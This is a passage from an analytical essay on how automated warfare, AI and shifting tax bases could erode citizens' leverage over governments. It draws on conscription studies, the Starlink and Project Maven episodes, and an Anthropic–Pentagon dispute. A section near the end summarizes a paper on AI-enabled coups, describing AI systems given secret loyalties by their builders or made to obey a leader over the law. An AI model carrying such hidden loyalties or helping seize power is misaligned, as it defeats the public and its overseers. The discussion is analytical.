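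The claim that ending conscription slowly weakens democracy is hard to disprove, because its supporters can always say that not enough time has passed. But if the claim is true, the effect should appear sooner in countries that ended conscription sooner. Britain ended the draft 44 years before Hungary, but its democracy has declined far less.

The evidence on pensioners and on Costa Rica supports the institutional explanation, at least for old democracies. But nobody has seen what happens when nobody needs most voters' work. Pensioners live among workers who share their interest in pensions, which may be part of why they are safe. If everyone depended on the government as pensioners do, people might have no leverage left except their votes, which have never had to protect them without other leverage.

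### Conscription and public support for war

The end of the draft may have had a narrower effect, which was to weaken people's control over decisions to go to war. The philosopher Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that ordinary people would hesitate to approve a war because they would have to bear its hardships. If soldiers are volunteers or machines, most people bear fewer of them and have less reason to object.

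In experiments for *Drafting Support for War*, Horowitz and Levendusky (2011) asked Americans whether a war was worth fighting and varied how the army would recruit its soldiers. Support was lower when there would be a draft. This result held in several settings, and self-interest explained it.

Later experiments complicate this. Kriner and Shen (2016), in *Conscription, Inequality, and Partisan Support for War*, asked Americans about defending South Korea. A draft lowered support among Democrats but not Republicans, and the drop was smaller if the draft would spread the sacrifice more evenly. In other results from their work, summarized by Peace Science Digest, a draft lowered support in both parties, but Democrats' support rose again when they learned that the draft would share the burden equally. These results suggest that some people object to an unfair draft more than to a war.

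Evidence from a real draft is also mixed. In December 1969 the United States began using a lottery to decide which young men to draft for Vietnam, so chance put some men at much greater risk of being drafted than others. According to Washington Monthly, Erikson and Stoker found that men with unlucky numbers turned against the war and still viewed it less favourably in 1997. Green, Davenport and Hanson (2018), in *Are There Long-Term Effects of the Vietnam Draft on Political Attitudes*, found no long-term effects. The evidence is therefore stronger for an immediate effect on opinion than for a lasting one.

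*Do Soldiers Get a Say?*, a study of France, Israel, Britain and the United States, found that public support for a military operation depends partly on whether people think the soldiers favour it. Soldiers who doubt a mission can warn voters about it, as Vietnam veterans did, but fewer people can give that warning if machines do the fighting.

### Whether governments fight less with conscripts

Public opinion restrains a government only if the government responds to it. In *Drafting restraint*, Margulies (2024) used data on 177 states from 1816 to 2011 to test whether countries with conscription start fewer conflicts. Margulies counted disputes in which a state threatened, displayed or used force, and compared conscription with the mobilization rate.

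Conscription on its own had no restraining effect. Each extra percentage point in the mobilization rate went with an increase of about 2.3 percentage points in the yearly chance of starting a dispute involving the use of force. Volunteer armies looked more aggressive than conscript ones only when more than about 4 percent of the population was in uniform, which is very rare. For the United States in 2011, the model's estimated chance of starting such a dispute is 22 percent with volunteers and 24.5 percent with a draft, a difference well within the margin of error.

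Countries that feel threatened are more likely both to conscript people and to start fights, as Margulies acknowledges. This could hide a real restraining effect of conscription. But Margulies adjusted for alliances, recent wars and the number of neighbours, and found no restraint even in democracies, where public opinion should matter most. The study is good evidence that a draft does not reliably prevent wars.

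One reason may be that avoiding service is easier than preventing a war. Henderson and Seagren (2014), in *Would conscription reduce support for war?*, point out that everybody benefits from peace whether or not they campaigned for it, whereas a man who gets a deferment keeps the whole benefit himself. More than 57 percent of eligible American men legally avoided service during the Vietnam War. Similarly, in the American wars fought with a draft, members of Congress with draft-age sons were less likely to vote for conscription than members whose sons were just too old.

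A draft also supplies the soldiers for a long war. The Washington think tank CNAS (2012) noted that supporters of the Vietnam War used conscription to keep it going. The American draft ran from 1964 to 1973 but did not stop the war, despite large protests and a change of president.

Whom a government drafts may matter more than whether it has a draft. Atkinson and colleagues compared American deaths in Vietnam before and after the draft lottery. Before the lottery, when local boards had more discretion, deaths were 32 percent higher in counties with uncompetitive elections than in counties with competitive ones. Afterwards the difference disappeared, and the United States moved to a strategy in which far fewer Americans died. President Nixon had already begun withdrawing troops by then, so the lottery may not fully explain the lower casualties. The change in who died is easier to attribute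 to it. The government had apparently been protecting the voters it most needed, as James thought Putin did in Moscow.

A model in Warren's *Volunteer Militaries, the Draft, and Support for War* could explain the mixed results. In the model, a government that needs strong public support to go to war does so more often with a volunteer army, while one that needs only weak support does so more often with a conscript army. If the model is right, ending the draft makes war easier mainly where the public already has a good deal of say.

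### Fighting with money and machines

Jonathan Caverley argued in *Democratic Militarism* (2014) that voters may prefer an expensive, well-equipped army and be more willing to use it. When the rich pay most of the taxes and few people have to serve, the average voter gets the full benefit of military power at a small share of its cost. This gives the voter reason to support more weapons and more wars, including wars with a poor chance of success. A government that fights often could be following its voters' wishes, so frequent wars alone do not prove that it has become less responsive to them.

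The argument depends on who pays for war. If a government replaced soldiers with machines and raised the money from ordinary voters, those voters would again have a reason to object. Borrowing would weaken that reason, because voters would pay much of the cost after the war.

Horowitz, Simpson and Stam (2011), in *Domestic Institutions and Wartime Casualties*, found that volunteer armies suffered far fewer casualties than conscript armies in wars between states. That is good for soldiers, but it also reduces one of the things most likely to make the public notice a war.

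Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, expects wars to become more frequent when a country can fight with machines and risk none of its own people, because its government then needs less political support to use force. Recent American practice fits this prediction. Crawford and Evangelista report that US forces carried out 529 air strikes in the first five months of Donald Trump's second term, compared with 555 in all four years of Joe Biden's. But most of those strikes did not need new technology, so the change in president explains more of the increase than the weapons do.

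The law gives clearer evidence that removing soldiers can weaken public control. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires an American president to end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress approves them. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya did not count as hostilities, partly because American forces faced little danger. Harold Koh, a State Department lawyer, defended that position before the Senate. In November 2025 the Trump administration made a similar argument about its strikes on boats it accused of carrying drugs. Officials said that drones carried out most of the strikes, from too far away for the boats' crews to endanger Americans.

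Koh has since warned, in a 2025 essay in the collection edited by Crawford and Evangelista, that the executive can use special forces, AI and cyberweapons on its own. Koh also blames Congress for going along with presidents, and judges for deferring to them. Congress could change the law to apply the 60-day limit to drone strikes, so its loss of control is partly its own choice.

Gartzke also expects wars fought with machines to last longer and settle less. Each side learns from fighting how much the other is willing to lose, but a country that sends only robots reveals little about this. Its enemy may conclude that it would give up if people started dying, as the United States left Somalia after losing 18 soldiers in Mogadishu in 1993. With no soldiers to kill, the enemy has more reason to attack civilians. Civilians would be at risk even in a war between two robot armies, because the side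 that lost its machines could still refuse to surrender, and the winner would then be tempted to bomb the loser's factories or people.

No war has been fought without human combatants, so these predictions rest on reasoning and on comparisons with air power. The war in Ukraine also shows that drones do not keep deaths low when both sides have them and still need infantry.

If Gartzke is right, however, a government that fought with machines would still need its people to endure attacks on their cities without demanding peace, even though it no longer needed them to fight. Voters could use that dependence to force an end to a war or to insist on better protection. This would be much harder for people under a dictatorship, because a ruler with an automated army could keep fighting even if they wanted to stop.

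## Who can still withhold the money and machines for war

A government that fights without soldiers still needs money and machines, and the people who supply them could bargain with it much as soldiers once did. Ordinary people pay most taxes today but make few weapons, so their bargaining power depends largely on where governments will get their revenue.

### When money began to win battles

Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, argue that money became decisive in European wars only some time after 1500. Cannon could knock down medieval walls within hours, so rulers spent enormous sums on fortresses that could withstand gunfire. They also began to train soldiers year-round and keep permanent navies. Military costs regularly made up 80 percent or more of government spending.

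Gennaioli and Voth collected 374 European battles fought between 1500 and 1800 and compared the tax revenues of the two sides. Until 1650 the richer side won less than half the time, and being much richer did not help. After 1650 it won more often, and its chance of winning rose with its revenue advantage. Over the whole period, a one-standard-deviation increase in the revenue gap raised the richer side's chance of winning from 54.5 to 62.8 percent. A larger population made no reliable difference after adjusting for revenue.

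The contrast between the two periods is less certain than it looks, because the statistical estimates use only 257 of the battles, 38 of them from before 1650. Gennaioli and Voth also say that they are testing whether the data fit their theory, not proving cause and effect. But the tax records show how far states diverged. The average person in England paid the equivalent of 1.5 days' urban wages in tax at the start of the period and 15.5 at the end, while the Ottoman figure fell from 1.7 to 1.5. Poland's revenue fell from half of England's in 1500 to 5 percent of it in 1780, and by 1795 Poland's neighbours had divided up the whole country.

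Their model explains why war made some states richer and destroyed others. A ruler can raise more tax by taking over collection from local power holders, such as nobles, but must buy them off or fight them. The winner of a war takes the loser's revenue. If money has little effect on who wins wars, a ruler who builds a good tax system mainly makes himself a more tempting target. If money matters a great deal, the ruler of a united country taxes more and attacks, while the ruler of a divided country may give up competing.

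In one version of the model, the ruler can also guarantee the power holders a share of the revenue, for instance by giving an assembly control over it. The guarantee costs him money but reduces their resistance. As money becomes more important in war, more rulers find this worthwhile.

Automation would presumably make money matter even more, since a government could buy fighting power without finding anyone willing to fight. If the model is right, such a government would still have a reason to make concessions, but only to the people who control its revenue.

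### Taxes on wages and spending

Most of that revenue now comes from taxes on work. The US federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, roughly half of it from personal income tax and a third from payroll taxes. Since wages make up about two-thirds of the income that Americans report, taxes on work probably raised around two-thirds of the total. Corporate income tax raised about $450 billion, which is less than a tenth of the total and half of what the Pentagon costs.

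While this lasts, a government with an automated army still needs tens of millions of healthy, trained and employed workers, even if it no longer wants them as soldiers.

However, individual workers cannot easily refuse to pay. Since 1943 American employers have deducted income tax from wages, and shops collect sales taxes. Someone who wants to withhold tax has to strike, buy less, work off the books or leave the country.

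Refusal works better when the government has to collect from each person separately. In 1989 and 1990, Britain introduced the poll tax, a flat local tax on almost every adult. Councils had to bill each person, and millions did not pay. In 1991 the government announced that it would scrap the tax. It had lost a good deal of revenue, but taxpayers also had influence as voters, because Conservative members of parliament feared losing their seats.

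If AI replaces workers, taxes on work will bring in less. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* takes a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the largest share of GDP that these taxes can raise:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. With ε set at 1 for illustration, the limit is about 38 percent of GDP when α is 40 percent, 17 percent when α is 80 percent, and 5 percent when α is 95 percent. Even the last figure is more than the roughly 3 percent of GDP that the United States spends on its armed forces. Workers could therefore keep some influence over war long after most income stops coming from work, though a government with other sources of money could do without their money.

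The paper recommends relying more on consumption taxes as wages shrink, because people would still be the main consumers. This would protect the government's revenue better than the people's leverage. People who live on government benefits pay consumption tax with money that came from the government, and if they protested by spending less, the government could cut their benefits.

### Taxes on a few firms

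A government could instead tax the companies that own the AI and make the weapons. In the earlier invented example, an army of 200,000 machines costs 6 billion. If ten million workers each pay 600, one worker's refusal makes no difference. But if five firms each pay 1.2 billion, the government loses enough money to buy 40,000 machines when one of them leaves.

Five firms can also agree on a common position much more easily than ten million workers can. They may be able to deprive a state of revenue without leaving it. *Token Taxes* points out that multinational technology companies already reduce their tax bills by transferring software and other intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries.

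The paper proposes taxing AI where customers use it, through a surcharge on tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies bill. A company could then avoid the tax only by giving up its customers. The cloud companies that run the models would check the token counts and report the tax due, so the government would depend on their cooperation instead.

A company's home government may also defend it. Canada dropped its tax on large digital companies in June 2025, within days of President Trump breaking off trade talks over it. The people and government of a country that rented its AI from abroad might therefore have little control over the revenue.

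The firms' owners would probably use their leverage to ask for low taxes, secure property and government contracts, as the creditors of Genoa and the regents of Holland did. They might also press for good schools or generous benefits if they needed skilled staff and customers with money to spend. But other people would gain from this only as long as the firms needed them.

### A state that owns the machines

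If a government owns the data centres, factories and robots, it can live off what they produce without taxing anybody. The people who run them may still be able to halt production. Oil states have faced this problem, with very different results.

In the autumn of 1978, strikes by Iranian oil workers cut production from almost 6 million barrels a day to less than 2 million, depriving the shah of most of his income. He left the country in January 1979. Staff at Venezuela's state oil company went on strike in December 2002 to force out President Hugo Chávez. Output also collapsed, but Chávez dismissed about 18,000 employees, restored most of the production within months and stayed in power until his death in 2013. The shah also faced a revolution in the streets, and his army finally declared itself neutral. Chávez kept the support of the army and many of the poor.

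A strike in a vital industry can help to topple a government, but it may fail if the government can find other people to do the work and troops to protect them. If the machines needed almost no staff, workers could no longer threaten the government by striking. Foreign customers and chip suppliers could still refuse to trade, but they would have little reason to do so on behalf of the population.

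State ownership is less dangerous where people already control the state. Norway's government owns much of its oil industry and a huge investment fund, and the country has remained a democracy. But it had been a democracy for decades before it found oil, and Norwegians still pay high taxes on their wages. A government that owned nearly all productive machines would leave its citizens very little to bargain with except their votes.

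### Google's staff and Elon Musk

Firms and engineers have tried to withhold military technology. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage, and Google took part. About 4,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest in 2018, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out work on weapons.

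The employees changed Google's policy, but the project continued under the data-analysis company Palantir. According to Severini, Maven grew from a $70 million contract, with $9 million for Google, into a $1.5 billion programme, with nearly $800 million for Palantir. In 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to work on weapons. The engineers met some of the six conditions, since they held something the Pentagon wanted, could withhold it and acted together, but the Pentagon had another supplier.

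Ukraine had no good substitute for Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. After Russia invaded in 2022, the Ukrainian army came to rely on Starlink for communications and for steering some drones. That September, Ukraine asked Musk to extend coverage to the waters around Crimea so that uncrewed boats could attack the Russian fleet. Musk refused, and the attack failed. He later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war.

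Musk, a private businessman, had effectively vetoed a Ukrainian military operation during a war. Ukraine could not compel an American company to cooperate, and it could not risk losing the service by retaliating. Ukrainian voters had no influence over him either.

SpaceX has also had leverage over the Pentagon. Severini writes that during the war with Iran, the two argued over which subscription uncrewed weapons needed, and that each drone ended up costing twice as much. SpaceX apparently used its position to get a better price, as one would expect of most suppliers.

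### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon tried to punish Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, for refusing its terms. Anthropic had worked with American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its contracts barred them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes these limits as purely contractual, because Anthropic could neither see directly how the military used Claude nor enforce the limits technically.

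In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI made possible.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused, despite his warning that he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from military work, or might use the 1950 Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

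President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even on non-military work. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Anthropic told the courts that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

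The Pentagon had used two laws, so the case went to two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the district court in California set aside the designation under the first law. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a proper chance to respond. She also noted that the government had acted inconsistently, threatening to treat Claude as essential to national security a few days before it declared the company a danger, and continuing to negotiate with Anthropic afterwards.

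On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. This law, passed in 2018, defines a supply chain risk more broadly. The majority held that it covers a supplier who might limit how a product works, and that what counts is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

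The rulings are mostly compatible because they concern different laws, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower law. But they conflict over free speech. Judge Lin found that the government was punishing a critic, while the appeals court found that it had excluded a company for rejecting an essential contract term.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed with the majority. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports her view that a company which openly states its limits and then holds to them is not the kind of danger the law was written for. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same treatment.

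On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree to a rehearing, because that court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In mid-November the case was still open and the designation under the 2018 law remained in force.

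The government has a reasonable argument about who should control the armed forces. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But in Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, he objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders could not be sure what they would be able to do. Voters can at least remove a president, but have no say in who runs Anthropic. But Anthropic's penalty went well beyond losing the contract.

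### Replacing, compelling or nationalizing a supplier

The obvious objection to Severini's view that states must now bargain with firms is that a state can use its laws, police and money to replace, compel or take over a firm that refuses to cooperate.

When a supplier refuses to cooperate, the government's easiest response is usually to replace it. This worked for Project Maven, and Hegseth was counting on it when he mentioned other vendors. But replacement takes time. The Pentagon allowed itself up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, and Severini reports that the military used Claude in its strikes on Iran despite the dispute. A supplier can therefore still have leverage during a war that lasts less than six months, even if the government could eventually replace it.

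Compulsion works best with a finished product. A government can order a steelmaker to deliver more of the same steel and check that it has arrived. But AI suppliers keep changing what they sell, so a government that seized today's model would still need willing people to build the next one. The appeals court used similar reasoning when it rejected Anthropic's argument that the company had no remote "kill switch". It said that each new version of Claude depends on how Anthropic trains it, and that the Pentagon could not rely on systems "trapped in amber".

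Severini calls nationalization "illusory" for a similar reason, since the staff of a seized company could leave. Past nationalizations are more encouraging for governments. The United States took over its railways in December 1917 and ran them until 1920, and Britain nationalized Short Brothers, a struggling maker of bombers, in 1943. Losing AI researchers would hurt a government more than losing railway workers, because researchers can take a lot of useful knowledge to another firm. But governments can stop people from leaving, as Britain did from 1941 when it barred workers in essential industries from quitting without permission. A government could also take over every leading AI company at once, which would leave the staff no domestic competitor to join. And if AI systems learned to do most of the research, the government would have less reason to care who left.

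The law can stop a government from seizing factories, even in wartime. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized America's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no power to do so, and he gave them back. Firms in a dictatorship have less protection. Chinese regulators halted the stock-market listing of the financial company Ant Group in 2020, days after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticized them, and Ma had no realistic way to fight them in court.

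These cases support a weaker claim than Severini's. Musk could refuse Ukraine because it had no comparable supplier and no authority over his company. Google's staff and Anthropic could decline to take part, but the Pentagon could turn to other companies, and Anthropic suffered heavily for refusing. Firms will therefore have most leverage over small states that buy their technology abroad, and over any state that depends on a single supplier. A powerful state with several suppliers at home can play them off against one another and, as Judge Henderson warned, punish one to frighten the rest. No government has yet tried to nationalize a leading AI company, so Severini's prediction about staff leaving remains untested.

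### Whom a bargain with suppliers protects

Rulers who depend on a few suppliers can't do whatever they like, but those suppliers don't have to protect anyone else. Gennaioli and Voth's model shows this, though its description of "accountable" states makes the point less clear.

Suppose a worker can earn 60 at home, where nobody can tax it, 80 by producing for the local district, and 100 by producing for a wider market. If a nobleman controls local taxes, he takes 20 of the 80 and the worker keeps 60. If the king takes over and opens the wider market, he can collect 40 of the 100, and the worker still keeps 60. The king might reduce the nobleman's resistance by setting up an assembly that guarantees him 10 of the 40. The assembly limits the king's power and gives the nobleman a right he can defend, but the worker still keeps 60.

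Real suppliers sometimes ask for more than money. One of Anthropic's two conditions, on surveillance, would have protected millions of Americans who had no part in the negotiations. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so engineers at competing companies may be able to act together on such questions. But the surveillance condition covered only Americans, and Anthropic could drop it at any time, as Google dropped its pledge on weapons. The people it protected had no right to insist that Anthropic keep it.

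When a contract permits all lawful uses, the law sets the limits. Americans who want to ban either of the uses Anthropic refused can still elect a Congress that will do so, and the ban would apply to the Pentagon whichever company supplied the software.

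## Using machines instead of soldiers against a state's own people

A ban passed by Congress protects people only if the government obeys Congress. A government that could easily put down any protest, strike or revolt might ignore the legislature and the voters. Tilly used "state making" to mean suppressing rivals inside a state's territory and "war making" to mean fighting rivals outside it. Machines that suppressed rivals at home would change condition 4, that taking by force is worse for the state than conceding.

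Using machines against a state's own people could end the bargain over soldiers even if every soldier sent abroad were still human. In the earlier invented example, an army of 200,000 cost the ruler 15,000 more per soldier if the soldiers were forced to serve, or 3 billion in total, so he granted rights costing 2 billion to get willing ones. If machines guarded recruits and caught deserters cheaply enough to cut the difference to 9,000 per soldier, consent would save him only 1.8 billion, and he would refuse the rights.

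### Why soldiers and police limit a ruler

A ruler who governs by force has to pay the people who use it. On 4 December 2024, as rebels advanced on his cities, the Syrian president Bashar al-Assad ordered a 50 percent pay rise for career soldiers. Many of his badly paid troops had already stopped fighting, and he fled the country on 8 December.

Watching a population also takes a lot of labour. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, had about 91,000 full-time staff and about 180,000 informers in a country of 16 million, or about one staff member or informer for every 60 people.

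Soldiers and police come from the population too. They may have relatives in the crowd, and they have to keep living in the country afterwards. They can refuse an order openly, or evade it by arriving late or aiming over people's heads.

Soldiers can also turn on the ruler. In 1958 the Iraqi monarchy sent troops to support the king of Jordan, but they marched on Baghdad and killed the royal family. Chin, Song and Wright (2022), in *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships*, use this case to show a dictator's dilemma, which is that forces strong enough to crush an uprising are also strong enough to overthrow him.

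### Petrograd, Leipzig, Tunis and Algiers

In March 1917, strikes and bread protests filled Petrograd, then the Russian capital, and Tsar Nicholas II ordered the garrison to end them. On 11 March soldiers of the Volynsky regiment fired on a crowd and killed dozens of people. The next morning the same soldiers refused to go out again, shot their commander and called on nearby regiments to join them. Tens of thousands of troops had changed sides by that evening, and Nicholas abdicated three days later.

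On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. Several thousand police, soldiers and factory militiamen stood ready, though some militiamen had stayed home. Local party officials could not get a clear decision from Berlin and pulled the forces back. The country's leader, Erich Honecker, resigned nine days later.

In Tunisia, police killed many protesters in the weeks before President Ben Ali fled on 14 January 2011, but the army did not save him. According to a popular story, its chief of staff refused an order to shoot, though Ben Ali may never have given one. Samir Tarhouni's disobedience is better documented. He headed a police anti-terrorism unit and detained members of the president's family at Tunis airport without orders.

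In October 1988 the Algerian army obeyed orders to crush riots and killed hundreds of people. During a mass uprising in 2019, it instead abandoned President Bouteflika. To find out why, Grewal (2023), in *Military Repression and Restraint in Algeria*, surveyed 2,235 people who said they were current or former members of the Algerian military. The protesters' nonviolence and friendliness towards soldiers seemed to encourage restraint, as did the memory of the 1990s, when repression had led to a civil war that killed more than 200,000 people. Reminding respondents that protesters wanted civilian control of the army, or that Russia supported the regime, made them more willing to repress. Grewal recruited the respondents through Facebook advertisements, so they may not represent the whole army.

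Machines would probably have made the most difference in Petrograd, where ordinary soldiers refused the tsar's order. In Leipzig the officials in charge hesitated, and they might also have hesitated to send machines. A government with machines still needs someone to order a massacre, but it needs fewer people to agree to it.

When soldiers refuse to repress their own people, the army also gains power for itself, so its refusal can bring down a ruler without making the next one responsive to the public. After the Egyptian army let President Mubarak fall in 2011, it took control of the transition, and in 2013 it overthrew his elected successor, as Neu (2018) recounts.

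### How much defection matters

In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to change a regime, expel an occupier or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Among 94 nonviolent campaigns, large-scale defections by the security forces made success "forty-six times more likely". Such defections had no significant effect on the outcome of violent campaigns.

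The figure of 46 is a ratio of odds, so it does not mean that defections make success 46 times as likely. If a campaign without defections has a one-in-three chance of success, multiplying its odds by 46 roughly triples that chance, to about 96 percent, ignoring partial successes. According to Grewal, Chenoweth and Stephan's later book gives a much smaller effect, with defections making success 60 percent more likely.

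Security forces defected in 52 percent of successful nonviolent campaigns, so nearly half succeeded without defection. In several of the European revolutions of 1989, civilian officials stopped supporting the government while the security forces stayed intact.

Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that the study does not show that defection causes success, because it did not record which came first. Soldiers may change sides when they see that the government is about to fall. Research by Dworschak, summarized by Peace Science Digest, supports this concern. It found that soldiers tend to join the side they expect to win, and that defection was less likely in states that divided their security forces into more specialized branches.

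Researchers also disagree about whether nonviolence makes soldiers defect. Stephan and Chenoweth expected it to, but found no significant effect. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, call the evidence "limited and mixed" and blame measures that lump different kinds of disloyalty together. They found that nonviolent campaigns made security forces more likely to shirk, criticize the regime or withdraw their support, while violent campaigns made them more likely to desert or change sides. Shirking takes the least courage of these, and replacing soldiers with obedient machines would remove it.

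Uprisings have become less successful even without governments using robots against them. Since 2010, fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent revolutions and only 8 percent of violent ones have succeeded, according to figures from Chenoweth reported in Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy*. One possible reason is that governments have become better at stopping their forces from defecting. A few refusals do not protect anyone if the government still has enough loyal troops. The Christian Science Monitor's *In Sudan and Myanmar, appeals to soldiers’ conscience*, a report on the resistance to Myanmar's 2021 coup, put the number of defectors at about 1,500 soldiers and more than 1,000 police. The army nonetheless held together.

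### Loyalists and conscripts

No government has yet used an autonomous army against a mass uprising. The nearest human equivalent is a force whose members are personally loyal to a dictator. To measure what such forces do, Chin and colleagues studied dictatorships from 1946 to 2010 and scored each one on signs of personal control, such as whether the dictator promoted officers for loyalty or created his own paramilitary force.

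In any given year, a dictatorship had a 3.8 percent chance of facing a major new nonviolent uprising. A one-standard-deviation rise in personal control lowered that chance by 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points, a reduction of between a third and a half. People presumably stayed at home because they expected the troops to shoot. When uprisings did happen, personally loyal forces repressed them more harshly, especially in the first year. The same rise in personal control lowered the yearly chance of a transition to democracy by a little over 2 percentage points, roughly equal to the average chance.

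Human loyalists have weaknesses that machines might not share. A dictator who promotes his relatives may end up with an army that can shoot protesters but cannot fight a foreign army. The units he neglects may also rebel, as in Libya, Syria and Yemen in 2011, where some security forces stayed loyal and others defected. If a ruler could buy machines that were both competent and obedient, he would not have to choose between safety at home and strength abroad. His forces might still split if rival commanders controlled separate fleets of machines.

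Conscripts are at the other extreme. In *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance*, Cebul and Grewal (2022) argue that people are more willing to protest when they think the soldiers are ordinary citizens serving a short term. During Algeria's 2019 protests, they reminded some respondents to an online survey that the army consisted largely of conscripts. These respondents expected less repression and said they were more willing to protest. Across countries between 1945 and 2013, conscription roughly doubled the yearly chance of a nonviolent campaign starting. It was also associated with larger protests, more defections and more success.

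These results are correlations, and they fit poorly with Ingesson and colleagues' finding that conscription had no detectable effect on transitions to democracy. But if the results are right, a mass army gave people two kinds of power over their rulers. The government needed conscripts to fight its enemies, and it could not rely on them to shoot their neighbours. Professional armies had already weakened both kinds of power before combat robots existed.

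### Machines that obey

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a paper from the research organization Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove the need for human cooperation, which has always limited people who want to seize power. A president who wants to stay in office illegally needs soldiers, officials and police to cooperate. If AI systems did their jobs, he would need far fewer accomplices.

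The paper describes several ways this could happen. A head of state could insist on systems that obey him rather than the law. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a secret loyalty, which they would keep after the army adopted them. Or a few people might have sole access to AI much more capable than anyone else's. The last two dangers threaten rulers as well as citizens. A president with a robot army could lose it to whoever controls the software, so he would face the same problem as the Iraqi king, but with engineers instead of generals.

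Gartzke's *Democracy and Robots* is more concerned with long-term rule by force. He argues that a state can make what it wants, buy it or take it, and prefers to take it when that is cheap. A government refrains from plundering its own people when repression would cost more than the plunder is worth. In modern times, human labour and wealth have become more valuable and harder to seize, which encouraged both democracy and the end of colonial empires. Robotic police and AI surveillance would reverse this by making force cheap.

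Gartzke also considers conflicts over what the government should do, rather than over who gets the money. People fight when they want very different things and the losses from rebellion are not too great. When they want similar things, they have little reason to fight, and democracy can survive. If repression takes few resources, a government can impose an unpopular policy that it would once have had to abandon or put to a vote.

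This argument comes from a slide presentation, which has no data to test it. It is plausible that governments use more force when force becomes cheaper, as happens with most things, but how much more depends on what force can obtain. Gartzke makes an exception for knowledge work, which a government cannot obtain by threats. A guard can see whether miners are digging, but a programmer's work consists largely of thinking, which a guard cannot observe.

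### Could machines hold a hostile country?

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* suggests that robots would follow orders human soldiers would refuse. In an online discussion of the essay, one reader replied that getting an occupied people to accept a new government is harder than winning battles. Without that acceptance, the reader argued, an occupier gets very little out of a modern economy, and no number of robots could secure even its mines against a truly hostile population.

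Occupiers have usually governed through local people. In July 1942, French police arrested about 13,000 Jews in and around Paris for deportation, using registers that French officials had compiled. Germany had too few police in France to do without them. A government that lost the cooperation of its own clerks and police would likewise struggle to find people, collect taxes and keep the water running.

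AI could make a government less dependent on informers and officials, who might lie to it. Cameras and phone records can identify people without a neighbour's help, and software can do much of a clerk's work. People could still hide things from the government.

A population can also make a territory worthless by refusing to work. In January 1923, French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main coal region, to collect unpaid war reparations. Miners and railway workers stopped cooperating, and coal deliveries to France collapsed. But the strikers lived on money from the German government, which printed so much that the currency became worthless. The government called off the resistance in September. By then the occupiers had brought in their own railway workers and were beginning to get the coal out. Refusing to work can therefore put strong pressure on an occupier, but only for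 a limited time, and the pressure is weaker when someone else can do the job.

Both replies are much weaker if the economy no longer needs the population. A government that gets its income from automated mines, power stations and data centres does not need miners to work willingly, and people without jobs cannot hurt it by striking. It could guard those sites and neglect the towns. Gartzke's exception for knowledge work would also no longer apply if AI did that work.

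Another reader of the essay made this point, and the first reader conceded part of it. A hostile population could still sabotage the mines, so robots could secure them only if the government were willing to kill or expel the people living nearby. A third reader called this willingness the crux. That is worrying, because governments have killed or expelled whole populations before, using human soldiers. When people's work has value, the prospect of losing it also helps deter a government from killing them. Without that deterrent, their safety would depend on the ruler's conscience, foreign pressure and their own ability to do damage.

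### Rebels with drones

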